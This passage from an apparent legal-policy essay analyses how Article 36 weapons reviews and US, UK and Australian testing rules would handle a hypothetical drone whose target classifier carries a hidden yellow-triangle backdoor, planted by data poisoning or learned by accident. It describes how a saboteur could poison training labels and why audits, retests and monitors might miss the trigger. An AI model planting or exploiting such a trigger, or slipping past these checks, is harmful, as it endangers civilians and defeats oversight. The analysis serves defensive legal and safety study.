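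Checking for sabotage is clearly part of the testers' job. The directive's definition of failure includes "infiltration into the industrial supply chain", along with jamming, decoys, coding errors and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. An employee of a labeling firm who slips pictures into the training set has infiltrated the supply chain. The definition also covers the accidental triangle from the army depot, because it includes any inability to perform as intended.

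The required tests might not find the triangle. One requirement is repeated cyber testing to verify that the weapon can survive attacks on its computers and networks, but the drone could resist every attempted break-in even if the triangle's effect were already in its weights. Another is to show that the AI is robust "according to design requirements". If those requirements mention fog, dust and darkness, the testers will try those conditions. They would try painted marks only if whoever wrote the requirements, perhaps years earlier, had thought to include them.

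The requirement to test against adaptive enemies is more promising. A team playing the enemy will cover, repaint and disguise its vehicles to see what the drone does, and may well put some odd marks in front of the camera. But it will mostly paint tanks, because it naturally wants to keep its own tanks from being hit. To find the triangle, it would have to ask how an enemy might get the drone to attack civilians, and then happen to try the right shape and color. The team could plausibly think to ask that question, since Senator Gallego (2026) warned the defense secretary in a June letter that adversaries could deliberately trigger incidents in autonomous weapons that the Pentagon had fielded in haste.

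The broadest requirement is for "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior". A tester could cite this to justify almost any search, including one for triggers. But the directive doesn't specify a method, so a tester who ran thousands of ordinary pictures through the classifier and saw nothing strange could report in good faith that the analysis was complete.

The provision most likely to expose the triangle is about data, and it sits among the design rules. The directive asks designers to choose, where appropriate, technology and data that the staff concerned can understand, explain and audit. Suppose an auditor takes this up and compares a random sample of training photographs with their labels. The poisoned photographs are 500 out of 100,500, or about 0.5 percent. In a sample of 600, the chance of drawing at least one is

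1 − (1 − 0.005)^600 ≈ 0.95

The auditor would not need to think of a triangle at all, because a school bus labeled "military" is plainly a mistake.

The audit could still fail in several ways. A sample of 600 would contain about three poisoned photographs on average, and an auditor might attribute three wrong labels to the carelessness found in any large collection. The audit would also miss the accidental version of the problem, because the trucks from the depot really are military and every label is correct. The directive calls for designers to make an audit possible but doesn't order anyone to carry one out. And if the army had bought a finished classifier from a company that didn't share its training data, the auditor would have no photographs to sample.

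### Correcting and retesting the drone

The directive partly relies on fixing problems after they appear. Tests must confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram a weapon's autonomy algorithms on new data, and the second senior review checks that they could correct an unintended behavior discovered in service. This would be very useful once the army knew about the triangle, because its engineers could collect pictures of civilian vehicles with triangles, label them "civilian" and retrain the classifier.

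Retraining without that knowledge would be much less useful. In the simplified score g + k × m, new photographs without a triangle all have m = 0, so training on them would change k very little. After several updates, the classifier might be better at recognizing tanks in snow but just as likely to attack the bus. Each update would also give a saboteur another chance to add pictures.

Every change after the initial operational tests must undergo further checks, mainly to ensure that it has not weakened critical safety features. Testers use automated tools and simulation where feasible, and they look for new "operating states", meaning new values of the variables that describe what the system is doing. They test each new state separately, as the director of operational testing requires. If the change alters how the system moves between states, they may have to test the whole weapon again.

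This approach suits software that engineers have divided into stages such as searching, tracking and firing. If an update added a "return to base" stage, the testers would know what to examine. The triangle adds no stage, and the drone moves from searching to tracking to firing on the bus as it would with a tank, so a list of its states would be the same for a sound drone and a corrupt one. A retest could still find the problem by comparing the labels that the old and new versions give the same pictures, but only if the pictures included a marked bus and the two versions gave it different labels.

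The senior officials must approve a system again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that they fall outside what the earlier review approved. Someone has to judge whether a change is that large, and the directive does not tie that judgment to how far the weights have moved or how many new photographs went into training.

### The office that checks the tests

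Much of this depends on the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office approves test plans, oversees testing standards and decides what data the services must collect after they field a system. In December 2024 the department issued a separate manual, 5000.101, on the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Applying such guidance takes people who understand both weapons and machine learning, and the office has since lost many of its staff.

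In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous size, and to give up its contractor support. He said an internal review had found redundant and nonessential work that slowed the delivery of weapons. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the decision reckless and said it would damage oversight of the military.

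The cuts reduced the number of people outside the services who can look at a test plan and ask what is missing. The directive still requires the tests, and each military department has its own test agency. Losing outside reviewers may matter less for ordinary faults, since the services have good reason to find out whether the drone can fly in the rain. Outsiders' unusual questions are most useful for finding problems like a hidden trigger that affects only civilian vehicles.

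Congress may give the test office more to do. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee added rules for autonomous weapons to its draft of the annual defense policy bill, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would write the senior review into law and make the test office responsible for ensuring that the weapons work as anticipated against adaptive enemies. In its budget request for the same year, the Pentagon proposed cutting the office's funding by two-thirds.

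The committee also wanted weapons to record the data and logic behind each choice of target, and it proposed a central collection of reports on failures, unintended behavior and near misses. If an operator stopped the drone just before it fired at a bus, a record of the picture and the label would go into that collection. After two or three such reports, an analyst might notice the triangles, even if nobody had thought of the mark in advance. But the drone would already be in service, and the method relies on an operator being there to stop it.

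### A revision ordered in 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on June 5, gave the secretary of war 90 days to update the 2023 directive and called for a review every year after that. (The Defense Department has used "Department of War" as a secondary name since September 2025.) According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, this puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. The deadline was September 3, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text remains the best public guide.

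The memorandum instructs agencies to adopt AI faster, remove unnecessary barriers and adapt commercial and open-source models, which would often mean accepting weights whose training data the government has never seen. But it also requires testing, and its definition of robustness includes performance "outside intended operating conditions". This definition is wider than the directive's wording, which ties robustness to the design requirements, and a tester could cite it to justify trying inputs that no requirement covers.

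Another clause comes close to banning backdoors. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or secretly modify an AI system on which American forces depend. A saboteur who knows about the triangle has that ability, because he can degrade the drone with yellow paint. But a contract only makes the supplier promise that there is no such weakness, and the supplier may sincerely believe it, because the labeling firm's employee will not have told anyone about the triangle.

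The memorandum may lead to better technical tests. It gave the National Security Agency's director and the director of national intelligence a role in producing standard methods for testing AI in national security systems, due within 120 days. Officials may classify some of these methods. If the methods included a search for backdoors, individual testers would no longer have to think of looking for one themselves. That would help more with the triangle than another general demand for rigor.

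Senator Gallego was concerned about the speed of the revision. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he asked the Pentagon what it was doing to prevent rules rewritten on a "compressed" schedule from causing unintended harm to Americans and allies. He also asked which of its staff and resources for reducing civilian harm it had assigned to the risks of autonomous weapons. Ninety days is enough to rewrite definitions, but it is a short time to develop a new kind of test and find out whether it works.

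### Britain's policy on dependable AI

Britain's main document is Joint Service Publication 936, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). Its cover note gives two aims, to adopt AI quickly and to assure the ministry's leaders and staff, Parliament and the public that the ministry is doing so safely and responsibly. The policy covers military AI in general, so it applies both to a drone and to software that plans deliveries of spare parts.

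The first part is public. It requires the ministry's AI to comply with national and international law and to follow five principles: human centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. It also gives guidance on quality, safety, security and assurance over a system's life, according to the summary in *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, an entry in AGORA, an online database of AI laws and policies. Assurance means gathering evidence that a system can be trusted for its purpose. The second part, a toolkit for assessing ethical risks, is not public, so an outsider cannot check whether a project team must answer any particular question about poisoned data.

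Each major organization in the ministry has appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer to oversee compliance, according to UK Defence Journal's report on the ministry's 2025 progress report. This gives the reviewing lawyer an obvious person to ask. But the officer works inside an organization that may want the weapon, which is also a problem with project teams in other countries.

The assurance evidence probably reaches the weapons reviewer in the documentation that the project team supplies, as is usual in Britain. The lawyers would then have better documentation than they would for a missile not covered by an AI policy. But the team would have collected the evidence to show that the classifier was dependable in general, and high scores on thousands of unmarked vehicles can show that very well without any tests on marked ones.

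The principle on bias could help in a way that the American data audit could not. An engineer checking for bias asks whether the training photographs represent the vehicles that the drone will meet. That check might reveal that most of the army trucks came from one depot, and a curious engineer might then notice the triangles on their roofs without having suspected sabotage or thought of a triangle beforehand. A security check on the labeling firm or a comparison of photographs with labels would have a better chance of catching the poisoned version, but the project team would have to decide that either was worth the time.

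### Australia's functional review

Australia has gone furthest in adapting the legal review. In March 2024, Colonel Damian Copeland, director of operations and international law in the Australian Defence Force, wrote in Articles of War that the force had revised its internal guide to weapons reviews. The guide takes legal officers through the traditional review and adds a "functional review" for new and emerging technology, including autonomous weapons. Copeland expected a trial of the new step to last 12 to 24 months, which would have ended it by March 2026 at the latest.

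A traditional review normally leaves the commander to apply the targeting rules, but that no longer works when software does part of the targeting. The extra step, a functional review, therefore examines the software functions that the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions govern. It can come before the traditional steps, or after them if the military is adding AI to an existing weapon.

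Copeland lists eight elements that such a review may include. For the drone, the reviewer would first identify the legal rules that govern its targeting function, chiefly the duty to distinguish military targets from civilian ones. The second element is the standard of compliance that function must meet to be lawful. This is difficult to set because the law doesn't specify an acceptable percentage of buses wrongly labeled "military", but this step at least requires the reviewer to look at the error rate. The reviewer therefore could not leave reliability to procurement, as the Dutch usually do.

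Next the reviewer identifies the operational context, such as a desert road with little civilian traffic or a town at the hour when schools close. The fourth element is to obtain technical, functional and performance data about the function. This element gives the reviewer the best chance to search for hidden behavior, because "technical data" could include the training photographs and the weights as well as a table of test scores. But an Australian reviewer would be following the guide's approach whether they asked for all of these or only for the scores.

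The reviewer then analyzes the legal risk in each context and decides how much human control the drone needs to be lawful. If a person must look at every target, the triangle becomes less dangerous even though nobody has found it. In the last two elements, the reviewer confirms who is responsible and identifies problems of reliability, predictability and explainability that create legal risk. An honest engineer would report that nobody can fully explain why the classifier gives the labels it does. The reviewer could then impose strict conditions, require more tests or refuse approval, and the published description does not specify which.

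The testing that goes with these elements uses hypothetical scenarios consistent with the weapon's normal or expected use. The scenarios vary the terrain, weather and tactical situation, and may show that the drone can do its job lawfully in one setting but not in another. Suppose the testers try ten kinds of vehicle on five kinds of terrain in four kinds of weather. These 200 combinations make a substantial test program and may show that the drone should not fly in fog, but none will include a yellow triangle unless the scenario writer adds one. The writer is more likely to do so with help from an engineer who knows about data poisoning, and Copeland does call for several disciplines to contribute.

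Australia's approach also spreads the review over the weapon's life. In the informative stage, lawyers tell the designers what international law will require. The determinative stage includes the traditional steps and comes before anyone uses the weapon in armed conflict. In this stage, the state decides whether the weapon is lawful. In the governance stage, the state monitors whether it remains lawful in use.

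The informative stage may be the most valuable for dealing with a hidden trigger. A lawyer involved before the ministry signs a contract can ask for the right to inspect the training data, records of who labeled each photograph, and tests by someone other than the supplier. By the determinative stage, the lawyer may have to work with whatever the contract allows. During governance, investigators could discover the triangle after an attack on a marked bus if they recovered the picture and did not attribute the attack to an ordinary classifier error.

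## What an approval assumes about a weapon's behavior

A lawyer who approves the drone relies on an argument that few people write down. In outline, it has four premises:

1. The system under review is the system that troops will later use.
2. Its behavior in tests represents its behavior in use.
3. Experts can inspect it well enough to foresee its effects.
4. The reviewer needs to consider only its normal or expected use.

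If all four premises are true, a weapon that passes the review is lawful to use within any conditions the reviewer set. No treaty states the argument in this form, but each premise has a basis in the main writings on weapons reviews.

### Where the premises come from

The premise that the system stays the same comes from the rules on modification. Lawand and colleagues hold that a state must review a weapon again if it modifies the weapon after approval, which implies that an approval covers only the version the reviewer saw. Buchan limits this to "material" changes. A state needs a new review if engineers adapt software that defends its own networks to pursue intruders into enemy networks, but not if they make a drone smaller and lighter to save fuel. Buchan therefore rejects the view, which Australia's guide adopts, that a state should keep reviewing an AI weapon throughout its life. The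 premise is harder to rely on for software, because engineers can change software so easily.

The premise about tests comes from the facts a reviewer is supposed to collect. According to Lawand and colleagues, these include the targeting mechanism's accuracy, reliability and failure rates. Those figures mostly come from trials, so they are useful only if the trials resemble the war. *New capabilities in warfare* (2013), Backstrom and Henderson's article on the engineering side of weapons reviews, cites a 2008 report to the Pentagon, which warned that automatic target recognition systems had worked in the laboratory but had not proved reliable with real data. Those failures at least became visible once the systems left the laboratory, whereas the drone could fly for years without encountering a yellow triangle.

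Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja write in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025) that reviewers need "a full understanding" of a system and must be able to predict what it will do when troops use it as intended. They doubt that reviewers of AI can always meet that standard. If nobody can explain how a system gets from an input to an output, its reliability may be difficult or impossible to assess. Companies also own much of the performance data, and contracts or trade secrets can prevent them from sharing it.

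Backstrom and Henderson were concerned about an older obstacle, military secrecy. The details of a weapon are often highly classified, and different people may have access to different parts. They urge lawyers, engineers and operators to work together "imaginatively" to get around this. That would help with a missile, because somebody in the group probably knows each relevant fact, but a group reviewing the drone could share everything they know and still not find out about the triangle.

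The rule that a review covers only normal or expected use comes from the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol, which Lawand and colleagues follow. This rule determines how much the other premises matter. If the triangle behavior falls outside normal use, the reviewer has no duty to look for it, and failing to find it is not a defect in the review. If the behavior falls within normal use, the reviewer needs tests or inspections that could find it, or another way to deal with the risk.

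### What the limit to normal use excludes

The commentary's reason for the limit is that almost any weapon can be misused. A soldier can murder a prisoner with an ordinary rifle. If the possibility of such crimes counted against a weapon, reviewers would have to reject all rifles, and reviews would no longer help anyone choose between weapons.

The commentary also separates unlawful weapons from unlawful uses. Poison is unlawful in itself, and so is a weapon so imprecise that it would "inevitably" cause indiscriminate damage. If someone uses a precise weapon to attack civilians, the law prohibits the attack but not the weapon.

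This reasoning does not fit the drone very well, because the crew is following the manual when the drone destroys the bus. Reviewers could also count the triangle against this drone without having to reject every drone, since most classifiers presumably do not have such a trigger.

A better argument for leaving out the triangle is that an expected use can take place in unexpected circumstances. Lawand and colleagues tell reviewers to ask whether soldiers could use the weapon lawfully in "certain foreseeable situations", which suggests that reviewers need not consider other situations. Flying the drone over a road is an expected use, but a school bus with a yellow triangle on its roof may not be a foreseeable situation. Whether this argument works depends partly on how the trigger got into the classifier and who might put a triangle on a bus.

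### A trigger planted by an enemy

Suppose an enemy intelligence service bribed the employee at the labeling firm, and its agents start painting triangles on buses when war breaks out. *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (Kwik, 2024) explains why an enemy might want this. An army whose weapons kill villagers may lose local support and may have to withdraw a whole fleet to calm the public. Or the enemy may not care what the drone hits, as long as the drone wastes its missiles and leaves the tanks alone.

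The case for excluding this trigger is that the enemy carried out the attack. Kwik discusses the *Oslo Manual* of 2020, in which experts set out how the law of war applies to new technology. They think a person who takes control of someone else's weapon becomes responsible for its use, depending on how much control they have and for how long. Partial control is enough if the person intends the weapon to strike civilians. Kwik agrees, and thinks backdoors are the kind of tampering most likely to count as an attack, since the enemy decides when and where the weapon goes wrong. On this view, the people who painted the bus attacked it and may have committed a war crime. The drone's owner did not choose the target and may have reviewed the weapon properly, since Kwik accepts that a state could carry out its Article 36 duties faithfully and still approve a poisoned system.

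But blaming the enemy for an attack does not settle whether the drone was fit for use or whether the state should have sent it to war. One side's violations do not release the other from its legal duties. Kwik holds that even where the enemy counts as the attacker, the owner must still monitor its systems and protect civilians from them.

Enemy interference is also one of the most predictable circumstances in war. Armies have long used smoke, camouflage, jamming and false signals against each other's weapons, and most of these tricks are lawful, so it would be strange for a review to assume that the enemy will leave a weapon alone. William Boothby, a weapons law specialist whom Kwik cites, argues that states must do everything feasible to keep their systems robust against known kinds of cyber interference that would make those systems indiscriminate. Kwik adds that this should ideally be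 part of the Article 36 review.

Some strikes may also fall outside the enemy's responsibility. Suppose the enemy has planted the trigger but not yet used it, and the drone destroys a local dairy's van because the dairy's logo, a yellow triangle, is painted on the roof. In Kwik's framework, the enemy counts as the attacker for unintended harm only if it could reasonably have foreseen that harm, and it may never have heard of the dairy. If the reviewer had excluded the trigger as the enemy's responsibility, nobody would have been responsible for preventing this strike. The review should therefore cover triggers planted by an enemy, although a state that took reasonable care may not be at fault for missing one.

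### A trigger planted by the supplier

A supplier might plant a trigger out of malice or because its own government ordered it to. It could also do so innocently if, for example, its engineers marked the target trucks with yellow triangles for a sales demonstration, trained the classifier to find them, and forgot to remove the behavior.

The argument for excluding a supplier's sabotage from a weapons review is that such sabotage is fraud. The state paid for a sound classifier and received a corrupt one, so it should go to court or to the police. A few lawyers in a defense ministry can hardly investigate every contractor for sabotage, and a review would take years if they tried.

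The argument for including hidden behavior in the review rests on Article 36 covering the acquisition of weapons. The state acquires the classifier with its actual weights, however the seller describes it. Buchan says a buyer has to carry out its own review because outsiders' claims about accuracy or effects may not hold up in practice, and because the buyer may plan to use the weapon in ways the seller never considered. This rule is mainly about relying on the seller's legal opinion, and reviewers will always have to accept some technical facts from the manufacturer. But if a hidden trigger makes those facts misleading, the legal opinion based on them will be wrong too.

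According to Kwik, a state's fault depends on the care it took. A state that recklessly approves a model built from unsafely collected data has probably broken its duty to review. That is harder to say of a state that took all reasonable steps to protect the data but was still defeated by a very sophisticated saboteur. Reckless shortcuts are not rare. Developers use public datasets without checking their origin, or pay outsiders to label their images, and Kwik notes that even the Pentagon has relied on gig workers for labeling in a drone project.

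This seems the right approach to blame, and it assumes that the trigger falls within the review's scope. Otherwise it would not matter how carelessly the state had handled the data. A trigger could also do more harm than a single faulty weapon, because a whole fleet of drones may run on the same model, and the trigger would then work on all of them.

### An accidental trigger

In the depot example, nobody planted anything, because the classifier picked up the triangle from ordinary photographs of army trucks.

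Since there was no sabotage or misuse, a lawyer who wants to exclude this behavior from the review has to call it a rare malfunction. But malfunctions still belong in the review, because failure rates are among the facts that Lawand and colleagues want reviewers to consider. Kwik points out that no system is completely reliable and that the law requires the best effort to spare civilians, not perfection. That is true, and it means a weapon can pass despite some malfunctions.

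Painted marks in general are foreseeable, although the lawyer could also argue that triangles on civilian roofs are not. Vehicles have logos, numbers, stickers and flags, and a reviewer can expect the drone to encounter thousands of these without being able to list them. Kwik warns that a model may work in the heaviest snowstorm and then fail because of a bumper sticker.

The accidental trigger also weakens the case for excluding planted triggers from the review. Suppose two classifiers have the same weights, but one acquired the triangle behavior from the depot's trucks and the other from a saboteur's photographs. They would fire at the same vehicles. If the review covered accidents but not sabotage, the reviewer would have to object to one classifier and approve the other. Article 36 requires states to determine whether the *use* of a weapon would be unlawful, and its wording does not make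 the answer depend on how the weapon came to behave as it does.

A trigger's origin affects how often triangles will appear. If a saboteur planted the trigger, the saboteur's allies will paint triangles on buses, whereas an accidental trigger may never come up. A planted trigger is therefore more dangerous, which gives the reviewer more reason to look for it.

### A trigger used by the state's own personnel

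Suppose a colonel in the army that bought the drone finds out about the triangle. He has triangles painted on the cars of a village he wants to punish, sends up the drone and blames a computer error.

The case for exclusion is strong here. The colonel deliberately attacked civilians, and he could have done so with artillery instead. This is the kind of misuse the commentary refers to, in which someone turns a working weapon against people the law protects. The best argument against exclusion is that the trigger helps him hide the crime, since investigators may well believe that the classifier made a mistake. But plenty of weapons make crimes easy to hide, and reviewers do not reject them for it.

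The answer changes if the practice becomes routine. Lawand and colleagues include in the review how troops will use a weapon under their doctrine, tactics, rules of engagement and operating procedures. Buchan likewise counts a "structural" way of using a weapon as a method of warfare, but not what particular soldiers do on one occasion. If a unit wrote the triangle into its procedures, using it would become part of the weapon's expected use.

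Such a practice might even be lawful. Scouts could stick yellow triangles on enemy fighters' pickup trucks so that the drone recognizes them as targets. But this would be a new method of warfare and would need its own review. The lawyer would have to ask what happens if a scout marks the wrong truck or a fighter sells a marked one to a farmer.

A review that excludes the colonel's crime still has to account for the behavior that made it possible. The same triangle could appear on a dairy van the next day, without anyone misusing the weapon. Once an officer knows about the trigger, the army will find it much harder to claim it could not have foreseen such a strike.

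### Knowing the risk but not the trigger

In most of these cases, the reviewer would know that classifiers can have hidden triggers but not that the one under review reacts to yellow triangles. Kwik limits the owner's responsibility to tampering that is "foreseeable and identifiable" and applies the same limit to weapons reviews.

Those two words lead to different answers for the drone. Data poisoning is foreseeable as a type of attack. The Pentagon's directive lists supply chain infiltration as a possible cause of failure. Kwik describes an experiment in which researchers made a classifier classify every number as an 8 when the picture had one extra pixel in the corner. But a well-hidden triangle may not be identifiable. Applied strictly, the limit would excuse reviewers from doing anything about hidden triggers, because a trigger is no longer hidden once someone identifies it.

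Kwik probably does not mean this, having argued that a state may violate its duty to review by carelessly approving a model built on unsafe data. The state would be at fault for ignoring a well-known way for triggers to get into a model, even if it did not know what the trigger was. A more sensible reading is that the reviewer must take reasonable steps against this known type of tampering but need not guarantee success.

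A hospital that uses donated blood is in a similar position. It knows that some donors carry viruses but not which donors do, so it relies on screening questions and blood tests. Few people would call the hospital negligent if an infected bag got through good tests. But if nobody had tested the blood, the hospital could not defend itself by saying it had no reason to suspect that particular bag.

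Lawand and colleagues take much the same approach to other unknown effects. If a weapon injures people in an unfamiliar way, they suggest asking whether the state has gathered all the relevant scientific evidence about the weapon's foreseeable effects. They also cite a rule of customary law that scientific uncertainty about environmental damage does not excuse a state from taking feasible precautions. Neither point was about software, but in both cases they treat ignorance as a reason to investigate further.

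For the drone, reasonable steps would include finding out who supplied and labeled the photographs, and searching for triggers with whatever methods exist. The reviewer could also set conditions that don't depend on knowing the trigger, such as keeping the drone away from areas where civilians drive. How much is reasonable should depend on how easily outsiders could have reached the training data and how much harm the weapon could do.

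The reviewer should also tell commanders what nobody could check. Kwik argues that commanders are entitled to trust a positive review, though they must watch for signs of tampering. If the reviewer ignores hidden triggers because they cannot be identified, and the commander then trusts the review, nobody will consider triggers until after one has caused the drone to hit a bus.

One objection is that reasonable steps may not be enough. A 2019 post on the ICRC's law blog argued that if it is uncertain how a weapon will perform in the field, a reviewer cannot determine whether using it would be unlawful. Applied strictly, this argument would rule out almost every learned weapon, because nobody can predict everything a large model will do. The post concedes that it may be impossible to remove all uncertainty, and that the law of war does not make clear how predictable a weapon must be.

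The opposite objection is that a duty to take reasonable steps requires too little when the available methods are poor. If no search for triggers worked well, a state could try the best one, find nothing and approve a drone that attacks buses marked with triangles, while still complying with Article 36. This seems to describe the law correctly.

### Whether the drone is an indiscriminate weapon

If the reviewer does learn about the triangle, they must then decide how the law applies to such a weapon. Article 51(4)(b) of the Protocol bans weapons that their users "cannot" direct at a specific military objective, and Article 51(4)(c) bans those whose effects they cannot limit as the Protocol requires. Both bans cover only weapons that are of a nature to strike military targets and civilians without distinction.

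The drone probably does not meet this description. Its crew can direct it at a tank, it labels 99 percent of vehicles correctly, and it aims accurately even when it attacks the bus. It would not "inevitably" cause indiscriminate damage, because it could go through a whole war without encountering a triangle.

The other side can reasonably argue that if an enemy can redirect the drone with yellow paint, its owner cannot, in an important sense, direct it. Boothby derives the duty to protect systems against known interference partly from Article 51(4)(b). Kwik likewise thinks that a state that releases "badly poisoned" systems could be responsible for an indiscriminate attack. That description might fit a drone triggered by a common mark, but it fits less easily if the trigger hardly ever occurs.

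Landmines show how narrow the general ban on indiscriminate weapons is. As Backstrom and Henderson observe, a mine that explodes when someone steps on it cannot distinguish a civilian from a soldier. Most states have banned antipersonnel mines by treaty, and Human Rights Watch's *US Cluster Munitions Plan a Deadly Regression* (2026) calls them inherently indiscriminate. Yet the customary rules Lawand and colleagues list for landmines do not prohibit them, but require particular care to minimize indiscriminate effects, and removal or neutralization after the fighting. The United States never joined the treaty, and it loosened its own limits on antipersonnel mines in December 2025. If general law permits a weapon that never distinguishes between civilians and soldiers, it is unlikely to ban outright a drone that fails to do so only when it sees a triangle.

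The ICRC is not satisfied with the general rules for autonomous weapons. In a March 2026 paper, it argued that people who activate such weapons cannot determine in advance exactly who or what the weapons will strike, and it called for new binding prohibitions and restrictions (ICRC, 2026).

Under existing law, the triangle matters mainly because Article 36 also requires reviewers to consider whether a weapon's use would be prohibited in "some" circumstances. Suppose a country requires a yellow triangle on the roof of every school bus so that rescue helicopters can find it. In that country the drone would be of a nature to attack school buses, and the reviewer should refuse to approve it for use there. If only one bus had a triangle, few lawyers would call the drone indiscriminate, though the children on that bus would be in just as much danger. The drone becomes unlawful to use somewhere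 between these two cases, but the Protocol does not set a numerical threshold.

### What happened to the 1 percent rule for cluster munitions

The United States once set a maximum failure rate for a weapon that endangers civilians when it fails. In June 2008, the Pentagon announced a 1 percent limit on cluster bomblets that do not explode on landing, which can act like landmines for years. The limit was a policy, not a rule of international law, and was not due to take effect until 2019. Human Rights Watch noted at the time that the policy did not restrict the use or export of even the least reliable types until 2018. Shortly before the announcement, 111 countries had agreed on a treaty banning cluster munitions.

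The 1 percent limit never took effect. On November 30, 2017, thirteen months before the deadline, Deputy Defense Secretary Patrick Shanahan signed a memo postponing it indefinitely, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Embraces Cluster Munitions* (2017). The department would keep its existing stocks until it had more reliable replacements. According to the news report *Pentagon puts off planned ban on use of cluster bombs*, Pentagon spokesman Tom Crosson said the military had been unable to produce cluster bombs with a failure rate of 1 percent or less, and that it was unclear how long this would take.

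People disagreed about how much of the old policy survived. The Congressional Research Service, which advises American lawmakers, wrote that the memo "essentially reversed" a requirement that had allowed no waivers, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Reversing Course, DoD Will Retain Cluster Munitions*. In CSBA's *Pentagon Eases Restrictions on Cluster Munitions*, the analyst Ryan Boone argued that the memo mostly kept the 2008 policy, including the 1 percent figure, but let the military keep using existing stocks. He thought the original deadline would have left a "self-imposed capability gap". Both descriptions can be right, because the figure remained a goal for new munitions but no longer prevented the use of old ones. By February 2026 the United States was reinvesting in cluster munitions, though Human Rights Watch reported that the country had not used any in its own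 operations since 2009.

A ministry that wanted a similar limit for hidden behavior should expect the same pressure. If suppliers could not meet it and commanders wanted the drone, a senior official could postpone the limit with a memo. A limit in a treaty or statute would be harder to drop, but governments might be less willing to agree to it.

A dud rate measured on one test range may also be a poor guide to the rate on a battlefield. Dud rates run from 2 to 40 percent depending on the type of munition and the conditions of use, according to the Center for International Policy's *Recommit to Restraint in U.S. Cluster Munitions Policy*. But testers can at least repeat the count in several places.

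For the drone, let e be the share of unmarked civilian vehicles that it labels "military", and let t be the share of all civilian vehicles that have a triangle. If the triangle always works, the share of civilian vehicles that the drone labels "military" is

(1 − t) × e + t

Suppose e is 0.5 percent. On a test range without triangles, t is zero, so the result is 0.5 percent and the drone meets a 1 percent limit. If the enemy then paints triangles on a tenth of the civilian vehicles in a city, the result is 0.9 × 0.005 + 0.1, or about 10.5 percent, which is more than ten times the limit even though the classifier has not changed. An enemy has no comparable way to decide how many bomblets will fail. A useful limit for the drone would have to apply to its error rate on vehicles that carry the trigger, and testers cannot deliberately measure that rate until they know what the trigger is.

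## Whether the system reviewed is the system later used

The first premise behind an approval is that troops will use the same system the lawyer reviewed. That is a fairly safe assumption for a rifle, but the drone could change within months. The army's engineers may retrain the classifier on new photographs, or the supplier may send a new version. The classifier may also keep learning from the drone's flights, if its makers allow it. Or the army may keep the same weights but fit a different camera.

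The legal test is much the same for all of these changes, though states and experts word it differently. In a 2016 statement quoted by Buchan, Britain promised a further review after "any change" in a system's use or capability. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert group's account of how international law applies to cyber operations, calls for one after "significant changes", but not after minor ones that don't alter a tool's operational effects. *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* suggests using the same standard for AI, though it acknowledges that the boundary is hard to draw in practice.

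### Four ways a reviewed system can change

Suppose the army's engineers add 20,000 photographs of vehicles in snow and retrain the classifier to make fewer mistakes in those conditions. Whether they need a new review depends on the rule. The British statement would require one, because better performance in snow is a change in capability. Buchan's test requires one only after a "material" change, and a lawyer could reasonably decide that doing the same job a little better isn't material. If the engineers also wanted the classifier to recognize boats, nearly any lawyer would call for a new review, because the drone would have a new kind of target.

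A supplier's update has to meet the same test, since it makes no legal difference who changed the weights. Updates come often. Goussac and Liivoja, in their post for the Lieber Institute, write that acquiring some military AI is more like buying a service than buying goods, because developers have to keep changing it to maintain its safety and effectiveness. A single review before purchase is poorly suited to such a system. The army may also know very little about an update. If the release notes list only better results in low light, the lawyer can't tell what else is different. If the contract lets the supplier update the classifier without notice, nobody will ask the lawyer to review the update.

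The doctrine is least settled on systems that keep learning after deployment. *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* argues that states must apply greater diligence to systems that learn, and that repeated reviews may be necessary, even during hostilities. But Article 36 is meant to identify an unlawful weapon before anyone uses it. If lawyers examine on Friday what a drone learned on Monday, it has already flown for four days with a classifier that nobody reviewed. A lawyer who approves a learning drone therefore has to approve whatever it might plausibly learn before the next review. That will usually be possible only if engineers limit the learning, for example by letting the drone get better at following a moving truck but not at deciding which trucks are military.

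Without such limits, 200 drones that each learn from their own flights would soon carry 200 different classifiers. An enemy could also manipulate what the drones learn. It could paint yellow triangles on its own trucks for a few weeks, until the drones learned that a triangle means "military", and then paint triangles on civilian buses so that the drones would classify them as military too.

It is also unclear who would carry out reviews in the field. *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* reports that, for cyber tools, a check by the military lawyers who advise on a particular operation may be enough. Germany reviews such tools alongside its operational planning, which the post offers as a possible model for AI. Buchan is more doubtful, because commanders and their legal advisers may lack the technical knowledge to review AI and may be unable to reach experts who have it. This doubt seems justified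 for the drone, because a lawyer at the front can judge whether to fly it over a market but would have little chance of finding out what its classifier had learned that week.

A change in the system's surroundings can matter just as much, even if the weights stay the same. A language model gets its instructions from a written prompt and can act through tools, which are other programs it can run. A model that summarizes reports for analysts has a very different function once someone rewrites its prompt and connects it to the software that assigns targets. This would probably be a material change under Buchan's test, as it is when network defense software starts pursuing intruders.

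New sensors can also require a review. In a 2017 paper for the UN talks, cited by Buchan, the Netherlands and Switzerland wrote that when a targeting sensor is a critical part of a missile system, the system's review has to consider it. From 2,000 meters, the drone's old camera may show the triangle on a bus as a single yellowish dot, too small to affect the label, while a sharper camera would show its shape. This seemingly minor upgrade would make the trigger start working, although nobody had changed the weights and the classifier's test scores had probably gone up.

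### How to judge whether a change is material

Buchan bases the test on the word "new" in Article 36, reasoning that a material change turns an existing weapon into a new one. Australia's guide extends the review to a weapon's "in-service use".

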